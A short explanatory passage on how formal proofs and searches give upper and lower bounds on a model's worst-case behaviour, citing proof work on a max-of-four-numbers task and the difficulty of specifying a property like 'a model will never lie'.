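A proof gives an upper bound on the worst case and a search gives a lower bound, so they are more useful together. If a search found a combination with a total of 30, there would be no point in trying to prove a bound of 1. If a long search never got above 0.5, a much tighter bound might be provable, although the search may have missed the worst combination.

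Each method also needs a precise definition of failure. Gross and colleagues can prove bounds on any formally specified score, and their task, finding the largest of four numbers, is easy to specify. Nobody has a comparable specification for a claim such as "a model will never lie".
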